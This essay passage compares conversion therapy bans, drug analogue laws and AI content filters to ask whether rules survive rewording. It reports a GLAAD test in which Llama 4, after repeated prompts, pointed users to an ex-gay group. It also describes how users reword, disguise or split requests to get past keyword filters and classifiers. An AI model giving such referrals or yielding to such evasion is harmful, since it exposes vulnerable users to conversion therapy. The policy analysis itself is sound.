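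Comparing effects hasn't settled the dispute either. Ashley relies partly on the US survey of transgender adults, in which those who recalled a professional's attempt to change their gender identity had 127% higher odds of ever having attempted suicide. *One Size Does Not Fit All* objects that the survey question could not distinguish conversion therapy from neutral care, because it left out whether the person had sought the meeting, whether the professional was assessing or treating them, and whether there had been any shaming or threats. Someone who badly wanted hormones might have remembered a careful assessment as an attempt to change them.

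*Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents* takes the opposite approach. It counts delaying or withholding affirmation as a change effort if the aim, stated or not, is to redirect someone's identity, including delay that clinicians present as neutral caution. It reports a consistent association between change efforts and harm, and cites interviews in which young people described the strain of having to prove that their identity would last. The two sides are partly arguing about different groups of patients. Neither the survey nor the criticism of it measures outcomes for patients whose therapists call their work exploratory, so it is too early to put the whole practice in either category.

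### How chatbots have answered

No known systematic study examines how chatbots answer requests about conversion therapy. The closest is a small test that GLAAD ran in April 2025, soon after Meta released Llama 4. Hendrix (2026), in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*, interviewed Jenni Olson, who directs GLAAD's social media safety programme, about the result. GLAAD asked the model for "help with unwanted same-sex attraction". The first reply described conversion therapy as harmful and listed organisations that support LGBT people. After the second and third prompts, the model also referred people who wanted to change their orientation to an ex-gay organisation.

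Hotspots Magazine's *Meta's New AI Sparks Outrage Over Conversion Therapy Suggestion* (2025) reports that the model listed conversion therapy among the things "some individuals explore", with a disclaimer that it was controversial. Olson points out that Meta's rules prohibit promoting the practice, so the chatbot did something that Meta's users are not allowed to do.

The test covered one model and a few prompts, and the organisation behind it campaigns against conversion therapy. Olson doesn't explain whether the later prompts repeated the phrase or pressed for something more specific, and in 2026 GLAAD did not know whether the problem remained. The test is good evidence that a model can handle the phrase well and then badly, but not of how often that happens. GLAAD used the finding again in its *Build for Everyone* (2026), a set of recommendations for AI companies. According to Axios' *GLAAD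 warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), the recommendations also repeat GLAAD's complaint that moderation systems wrongly suppress legitimate LGBTQ content.

Researchers have done more work on related uses. *AffirmativeAI* (2024) describes LGBTQ people who ask chatbots for advice about discrimination or use them to practise coming out, sometimes because nobody around them offers that support. It warns that chatbots may not grasp these users' emotional needs. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports a study in which researchers posed as teenagers in trouble. General-purpose chatbots failed to suggest a helpline or similar resource in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse overall. A teenager who is frightened of being gay could easily turn to a chatbot and not be directed to help either.

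### Five requests with one phrase in common

As Olson notes, both promoters of conversion therapy and people struggling with their sexuality use the phrase "unwanted same-sex attraction". From the phrase alone, a reader can tell that the writer has come across it somewhere, but not who finds the attraction unwanted. The five requests below are invented.

| Who is asking | Request | What the words leave open | Context that would help |
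|---|---|---|---|
| A counsellor | "Plan eight sessions for a 16-year-old with unwanted same-sex attraction." | Whether the sessions should reduce the attraction or the distress | Who set the goal, and what would count as success |
| A teenager | "How do I get rid of unwanted same-sex attraction? I can't tell anyone." | Why it is unwanted, and whether the teenager is in danger | Any mention of self-harm, or of trouble at home |
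| A survivor | "I had two years of therapy for 'unwanted same-sex attraction'. Why do I still feel broken?" | Whether the survivor wants an explanation, support or redress | Where and when the therapy took place |
| A historian | "What did ministries in the 1990s offer people with 'unwanted same-sex attraction'?" | Very little | Which country or ministry |
| A parent | "Where can my son get help for unwanted same-sex attraction?" | Whether it is the son or the parent who doesn't want it | Whether the son has asked for help |

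The counsellor may be asking for a programme to change the client's orientation. A model could plan sessions that first check that the client is safe and establish what each person involved wants. Later sessions could deal with shame, loneliness and any conflict with family or faith, without steering the client towards an orientation. The model should leave out exercises for weakening the attraction and tell the counsellor that it has done so. The counsellor may reply that the client chose the goal, which may well be true, but the exercises would still be the same.

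A bare refusal would be the worst answer for the teenager, who might then type the phrase into a search engine. GPAHE did this on Google in 2023 and found promoters of conversion therapy. The model should first ask whether the teenager is safe. It can explain that same-sex attraction is not an illness, and that attempts to get rid of it rarely work and may do harm. It should also suggest a confidential helpline. It shouldn't urge the teenager to tell their parents, because their reaction is unpredictable, and it needn't argue with the teenager's religion.

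Jackson's account of the harm gives part of the explanation the survivor is asking for, which is that people who try to reach an impossible goal often blame themselves for failing. The model could also suggest how to find a therapist who won't raise the question of changing again. If the therapy took place in Colorado, it might mention that former patients now have longer to sue.

The historian can have a full answer, including the ministries' theories, methods and vocabulary. But writing a complete set of exercises in the style of a 1990s ministry is different from describing what it taught, because anyone could use the exercises as a programme of change, even if the historian requested them for scholarly reasons.

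The parent may have picked up the phrase from a website without knowing who uses it. The model can explain that some providers use it to advertise conversion therapy, and that the son is not ill. It can also suggest that the parent ask him what he wants. If he would like to talk to a professional, the parent could ask any therapist they are considering what would count as success.

Context makes all five answers more useful, but the model rarely has to verify it. A conversion therapy provider who posed as a historian would get a history, and one who posed as a teenager would get a helpline number. The counsellor's identity matters more, because a real counsellor might have a legitimate use for clinical detail. Even so, a plan that doesn't try to change the client's orientation is safe to give to someone who falsely claims to have a licence.

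### Rewording for other reasons

Suppose a keyword filter blocks the survivor's message because it contains a listed phrase, and the survivor gets through by writing "bad counselling" instead. The new wording only corrects a false alarm, because the rule behind the filter was never meant to stop survivors' questions. It still looks exactly like evasion, since the survivor reworded the same question after a block and did mean to get past the filter.

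Other people reword a request because the model misunderstood it. The historian might receive a list of helplines and reply that the question was about the 1990s. The counsellor might explain that the sessions were always meant only to help with distress, in which case the plan without the exercises is what the counsellor wanted.

New wording can also change a request by accident. This apparently happened often when testers tried to hide questions about weapons from Anthropic's prototype classifiers by disguising them.

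Rewording therefore doesn't prove evasion on its own, and a company learns more by comparing what each version asks the model to produce. If the counsellor asks for the missing exercises as a short story, then as a "masculinity workshop", then as homework for a course, every version would yield much the same exercises. The company can reasonably treat the requests as an attempt to get round its rules. A parent who first asks how to get rid of a son's attraction, then how to talk to him about it, and finally how to support him has ended up asking for something different.

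## Whether a rule can last when its wording can be avoided

A counsellor who has already asked for the same exercises as a short story, a workshop and a homework assignment can think of a fourth version in less than a minute. Conversion therapy providers have been finding new descriptions since the 1980s. Cases like these suggest a general argument that no rule against such conduct can be durable:

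1. New wording is cheap.
2. Whatever a rule's text says, its enforcement reacts to wording.
3. Rule-makers update their rules more slowly than people change their wording.
4. A rule broad enough to catch every wording stops too much that is allowed.
5. So the rule either catches less and less of the underlying conduct or stops more and more permitted conduct.

The conclusion follows if a narrow rule falls behind and widening it has too many drawbacks. Even then, the rule would catch some violations, because many people never reword anything. In the study of Chinese video platforms, roughly two thirds or more of the harmful videos had no disguise. The premises are also matters of degree, and they apply differently to a conversion therapy ban and to an AI system.

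### The price of a new wording

A therapist can rewrite a website in ten minutes but loses clients by doing so, because anyone who advertises to strangers has to stay recognisable.

Only the model has to understand an AI user's request, so the user can write it in code, in another language or in a story about a chemist. But disguise has a drawback here too, because it can spoil the question, as it apparently did for many of the people who tested Anthropic's prototype classifiers. Failed attempts also leave a record, so a company can close an account after forty of them. A conversion therapy provider can try any number of slogans without anyone keeping count.

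New wording is therefore easier for AI users than for providers, though it still takes some effort. But evasion can persist even when it is difficult. In 2025 Europe's early warning system recorded 50 new psychoactive substances (drugs that act on the mind), according to EUDA (2026), the European Union's drugs agency. That is about one a week, even though each new drug needs a chemist, ingredients and customers willing to take it.

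### What enforcement reacts to

Colorado's 2019 ban applied whatever the provider called the practice, but enforcement depended on complaints. A parent who doesn't realise what "sexual integrity counselling" involves has no reason to file one. Renaming the practice therefore didn't change a therapist's liability under the ban, but it could reduce the chance of getting caught.

Rewording a banned request can get it past a keyword filter but is less likely to get it past a classifier. A disguised request may also fail because a model has to work out what the user wants before it can comply, and if it can do that, it may also be able to recognise that the request is prohibited. Conversion therapy laws have no equivalent check, since a client who understands a provider's euphemism may be the person the provider hoped to attract.

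This argument has some gaps. The model that checks a request is often smaller than the one that answers it, so it may fail to decode something that the larger model understands. Anthropic's probe reduces this problem because it reads the main model's internal numbers. A model may also recognise that a plan would steer a teenager away from being gay but still write it because the user says the teenager chose the goal. And a user can split a task into ten questions asked on ten different days, so that no single question reveals what the task is.

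Checking the output helps with some of these cases. A conversion therapist performs the banned act in a private room, and a licensing board hears about it afterwards, if at all. An AI system produces the banned content itself, so the company has the full text and can run a classifier on it before the user sees it. A user can ask for a coded answer, but the system then has to write one that gets past the classifier and that the user can still decode.

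Checking an AI's output helps most when most of the harm comes from the text itself, as with instructions for making a weapon. The harm from a conversion therapy plan comes later, over months of sessions that the company never sees. A therapist could also use a harmless plan for building a boy's confidence to try to make him straight, and checking the output would not reveal that.

### How fast rule-makers respond

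Suppose everyone adopts a new phrase every T months, and the rule-maker takes L months to add each phrase to the rule. The rule then covers a share of 1 − L/T of the conduct, or none of it if L is longer than T. If providers keep each phrase for three years and a platform takes a month to list it, the platform's rule covers 35/36 of the conduct, or about 97%. If a legislature takes four years to list each phrase, its law covers none of the conduct.

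Legislatures are often slow to act. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a temporary order controlling a class of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic painkiller. Congress extended the order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), and made it permanent only in July 2025. Colorado kept its definition of conversion therapy for seven years but moved faster under pressure. Its new definition took effect three months after the Supreme Court's ruling.

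A company can change a written policy in an afternoon and retrain a classifier in days or weeks. That is much faster than a conversion therapy provider rewords its brochure, but much slower than a user who tries a new wording every minute. Daily updates would not stop that user, but they do help once a successful wording spreads, because thousands of people may then copy it for weeks.

Being slow to change a rule is a problem only if the rule goes out of date. Colorado never had to amend its conversion therapy ban to cover "SAFE-T" or "reintegrative therapy", because the definition did not rely on names. The state later rewrote it because of *Chiles v. Salazar*, not because providers had adopted new names.

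### What drug law has tried

The fourth premise, that a broad rule stops too much, is harder to test on conversion therapy bans because boards have rarely enforced them. Drug law offers more evidence. Chemists can often alter a banned drug slightly and keep its effect, and governments have responded by banning drugs by name, by chemical class or by effect.

| Rule | What triggers it | The usual way round it | What it may wrongly stop |
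|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of named compounds | A listed molecule, under any brand name | Make a molecule that isn't listed | Very little |
| US Federal Analogue Act, 1986 | Similarity to a listed drug | Dispute the similarity in court | A substance that a jury misjudges |
| US control of fentanyl-related substances, 2018 and 2025 | Any of five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure | Switch to another family of opioids | Inactive or medically useful compounds |
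| UK Psychoactive Substances Act, 2016 | An effect on the mind | Sell out of sight | Harmless substances that nobody thought to exempt |

Lists of banned items are slow to update. DEA officials said that a temporary order to control one new fentanyl compound typically took more than a year, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. From 2016 to January 2018, the DEA identified 26 new fentanyl analogues (compounds with a related structure), or about one a month.

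### Similarity, as judged by a jury

In 1986, Congress had tried to cover new drugs that chemists might design to avoid the list of banned ones. Under the Federal Analogue Act, courts treat an unlisted substance as a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted category, if it is intended for human consumption and meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. Its effect must also be substantially similar or greater, or the seller must claim or intend that it is. The government accepted this reading in *McFadden v. United States*, a 2015 Supreme Court case available on FindLaw.

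Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with powders known as "bath salts", under names such as "No Speed" and "The New Up". He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption" or listed the controlled substances and analogues they supposedly did not contain. He seems to have hoped this wording would put his products outside the Act.

McFadden's labels didn't persuade the jury, which convicted him on all nine counts. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what McFadden had to know. Prosecutors had to show either that he knew the substances were controlled or that he knew the features that made them analogues. His labels could help prove that knowledge, since a seller who uses the Act's phrases has probably heard of it. His comparisons with cocaine could also count against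 him, because the Act covers effects that a seller merely claims. Colorado's 2019 conversion therapy ban used the word "purports" in much the same way.

The Act is hard to evade by relabelling but also hard to apply. Each side brings chemists, and jurors have to decide between them. Federal prosecutors told GAO of one substance, unrelated to fentanyl, that counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third. NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief by criminal defence lawyers, argued that appeals courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity. The brief was written to support McFadden, but the prosecutors' example makes its complaint credible.

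The Justice Department has called these prosecutions fact-intensive and burdensome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*. Some synthetic drugs also fall outside the Act because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several kinds of drug. Officials in some offices told GAO that they avoid using the Act when they can and bring charges over a listed drug instead. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 fentanyl analogue cases included another Schedule I drug.

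### A class defined by its structure

The DEA's 2018 order removed the need to argue about similarity by covering any compound that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms with another. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and the effects of many of them are unknown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

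Reports of unlisted fentanyl analogues in police seizures and undercover purchases then fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. Much of this 89% drop comes from a change in what the DEA counted as unlisted. Shortly before the order, the agency had listed 11 analogues by name. Laboratories reported those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including those reports brings the total to 5,852, a drop of only 17%.

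The count of new compounds is better evidence that the order worked. The DEA identified 12 new analogues in the 30 months after the order, compared with 26 in the 25 months before. The new ones were also rarer. Acryl fentanyl, an earlier compound, had turned up more than four times as often as all 12 combined. GAO did not try to determine the cause, and China, a major source of these drugs, adopted its own class-wide control in May 2019. But the order probably had some effect, because chemists have less reason to change a compound slightly if doing so no longer makes it legal.

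The order seems to have had this effect with very few trials. Prosecutors had used the class-wide provision in only eight cases by the end of 2020. Like Colorado's lack of recorded enforcement, so few cases could mean that people obeyed the rule or that officials rarely used it, but here laboratories independently counted the drugs.

A rule can stop people from inventing substitutes while they carry on with the original. The class ban did not end the wider fentanyl problem. Federal courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking fentanyl itself in the 2019 financial year and 3,639 in 2024. For analogues, including those listed by name, the number rose from 126 to 348. Sentences reflect police priorities as well as crime, but there is no sign in these figures that the trade shrank.

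They can also switch to something the definition leaves out. Nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, have a different structure from fentanyl. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* warned that China's control of ten nitazenes might push the market towards new derivatives or a third family, the orphines. According to Euronews (2026), the orphine family has grown rapidly since 2024, with nine new orphines identified and more than 30 deaths linked to them. This growth fits the warning but doesn't show that China's controls caused it.

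A 2019 bill in Congress took another approach, proposing to control every drug that activates the mu opioid receptor, the part of a nerve cell through which morphine works. That definition would cover families of opioids that nobody has invented yet. It would also cover morphine, so hospitals would need an exception.

### A ban defined by effect

The United Kingdom went furthest with its Psychoactive Substances Act, which since May 2016 has banned the supply of anything that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, along with alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Drugs already controlled under the older Misuse of Drugs Act stay under that law.

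The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) is a mostly favourable assessment by the department responsible for the Act. It found that 332 retailers had stopped selling new psychoactive substances, and that 31 "head shops", which specialised in drug paraphernalia and legal highs, had closed. Many did so before the police acted. One officer said 14 of the 24 shops in his area shut in the week before the Act began, before officers could deliver a warning letter. Use of the substances fell considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24.

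Police had made 492 arrests by the end of 2016, and the review counted about 270 prosecutions and 170 sentences in all. Defendants argued that laughing gas was a medicine, that it was not psychoactive, and that laboratory tests could not prove the effect of synthetic cannabinoids. The courts rejected all three arguments. The Home Office found no evidence that the Act had harmed any exempt trade, and no need to change the list of exemptions. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, because the rule was about as broad as a drug law can be and apparently stopped little that it should have allowed.

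The Act was less successful at stopping supply. Street dealers became the main source, especially for synthetic cannabinoids, and use in prisons continued or grew. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a British group that campaigns for drug law reform, called the results an "extensive failure", partly because new drugs kept appearing. It also pointed out that adults who gave up the new substances may have switched to other drugs, which the review could not rule out. "Failure" is a harsh word for a law that ended open sales in shops, but the Act did not achieve one of its main aims, which was to end the cycle of banning drugs and seeing new ones replace them.

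Chemists kept inventing new drugs even though the Act already covered all of them. The Home Office suggests that sellers may still have wanted to avoid the Misuse of Drugs Act, which carries heavier penalties, and that manufacturers may have been designing drugs to evade other countries' laws. AI companies should expect something similar, because wording invented to beat one company's filter will also turn up at another's.

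The Act moved sales from shops to dealers with no fixed premises. A conversion therapy ban that binds only licensed professionals similarly leaves the work to unlicensed coaches, although the dealers are breaking the law and the coaches usually aren't. The evidence for such a move is also much better in the drug trade, since nobody has documented therapists giving up their licences to avoid a ban.

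### Where chemistry differs from language

A laboratory can identify a listed stimulant even if it is renamed "The New Up", so someone who wants to evade the list has to change the molecule. This makes a list of compounds much harder to evade than a list of words. The closest equivalent in the regulation of therapy would be a list of techniques, which a therapist could evade only by doing something different in the session.

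Chemists who examine the same powder should also agree on its molecular structure, regardless of who sold it or why. A legislature can define a chemical class with almost no borderline members, but no similarly precise definition exists for promoting conversion therapy. Two moderators who read "we help people with unwanted attraction" may disagree about what it offers, and both may need to know who wrote it.

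Language is easier to regulate than chemistry in one respect, because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning, while a small change to a molecule can transform its effect. Carfentanil is fentanyl with six extra atoms, and it is about 100 times as strong. Naloxone is close to heroin in structure but reverses a heroin overdose. A class of drugs defined by structure may therefore include a future medicine as well as a poison. A keyword filter makes the same kind of mistake when it blocks a survivor's account of conversion therapy, but a classifier that responds to meaning may avoid it.

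Effects are difficult to test in either field. Scientists can't ethically give people an unknown opioid, so American experts infer its effect from other evidence. British prosecutors rely on laboratory tests and have to wait for someone to run them on a new compound. An AI company can examine the answer, but it has to predict what a reader will do with it.

The British Act's success with exemptions is also hard to copy. Parliament could list in a few lines nearly everything people legitimately consume for its effect on the mind. Survivors, historians, novelists, worried parents and others have too many legitimate reasons for writing about sexuality and therapy to list. The fourth premise is still fairly strong for this subject, but it is weaker for chemical weapons, where harmless questions are usually further from the prohibited ones and Anthropic's classifiers worked adequately while refusing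 only a very small share of traffic.

### What a state owes that a company does not

A broad rule is riskier for a state than for a company, because a state needs a legal justification for restricting speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the exemptions that protected supportive counselling helped Chiles show that Colorado had favored one viewpoint. The First Amendment does not bind a private company in the same way. Anthropic can refuse a biologist's lawful question about virology as a precaution, and the biologist has no free speech claim against the company.

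A biologist whose question is wrongly flagged can complain or move to a competitor, so false alarms do hurt the company. But the company can decide how many to accept, and it can make each one less harmful by sending the question to a weaker model. A court, by contrast, can't convict someone of a milder offence just because it is unsure whether they committed the more serious one.

Criminal law must also give people fair notice of what it forbids. McFadden argued that the Analogue Act would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew the relevant features of his products. The Supreme Court found the statute clear enough, and added that requiring proof of knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness. A company, by contrast, can publish a general usage policy and keep its classifier's detailed instructions private. This makes evasion harder because users have to guess what triggered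 a block, but it is unfair to innocent users, who have to guess too.

The difference in obligations makes sense given the possible consequences of a mistake. Under federal law, trafficking ten grams of a mixture containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue can carry a minimum sentence of five years in prison. Civil rights groups told GAO of at least three prosecutions involving benzylfentanyl, which has no pharmacological effect and which the DEA had removed from control in 1986. When a classifier wrongly blocks a parent's question about bleach, the parent has to look elsewhere for an answer. Companies can reasonably use broader rules than legislatures should, at least while the worst penalty they impose is closing an account.

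### Kaplow on when to decide

These laws differ in how much their drafters decided in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes this the main distinction between rules and standards. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards.

A food safety law, for example, could require stalls to keep fish below 5°C or "at a safe temperature". Either way, someone has to find out what temperature is safe. Legislators pay for that research once if they specify the temperature in the law. Leaving it out saves them the money, but every stallholder then has to guess and every court has to hear from experts.

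A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost if people will use it often enough. Suppose it costs an extra W to write and saves d each time someone has to apply the law. The rule is cheaper overall once it has been applied more than W/d times. If it costs an extra $200,000 to write and saves $20,000 in experts' fees per case, it recovers the extra cost after ten cases. Cases that never reach a court also count, because stallholders save money when they check a thermometer instead of hiring a lawyer.

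When people can avoid a rule by rewording, the rule has less time to justify the effort of writing it, because only the applications that take place before it goes out of date count towards W/d. A list of therapy names that providers abandon within a year may never be used to decide ten cases. The same list could be well worth writing for a platform that checks millions of posts a day, even if it is useless within months.

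Suppose an AI company spends $500,000 on a new classifier that costs one cent less per request than having a large model reason about each one. At 10 million requests a day, the company breaks even in five days, so the classifier is worth building even if users find a way around it in a month. If reasoning becomes cheaper and the saving falls to a tenth of a cent, breaking even takes 50 days, and a classifier that users get around in a month loses money.

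Standards therefore become more attractive when judging each case takes less effort. This weakens the argument that bans can't last, because a standard doesn't have to anticipate the next wording. Courts can't expect the same reduction in effort. Each new jury in an Analogue Act case has to learn the chemistry from scratch, and its verdict doesn't bind the next one. Britain's courts did better with laughing gas. Once the Court of Appeal had ruled that it was psychoactive, later courts could treat the question as settled, so a single appeal had turned the standard into a rule on that point.

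Kaplow separates when a decision is made from how complex it is. The fentanyl class is more complicated than the Analogue Act's phrase "substantially similar," but it leaves far less to argue about in court. Like that phrase, short principles in an AI company's policy leave decisions for later. A person or model still has to decide what "care" requires when a teenager asks how to stop being gay.

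An AI company can also decide late and still prevent harm, because its model applies a standard after receiving the exact wording of a request but before answering it. A jury considers whether a powder is an analogue only after people have taken it. The company can't prevent harm this way when the harm depends on what the user does next. It also still gives up the main advantage of a rule over a standard, which is that users can know in advance whether the model will answer.

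Legislators have also combined lists with broad definitions. Britain kept adding drugs to its older list after 2016, including 29 in June 2017, so that the most harmful ones carried heavier penalties while the broad Act covered new ones. The U.S. *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) lets the Attorney General publish a list of compounds in the class, but a compound missing from the list is still illegal if it fits the definition. An AI company can write its policy the same way, with a general description of conversion therapy followed by the names that providers currently use. The names make easy cases quick to decide, and the description still covers a provider who invents a new name.
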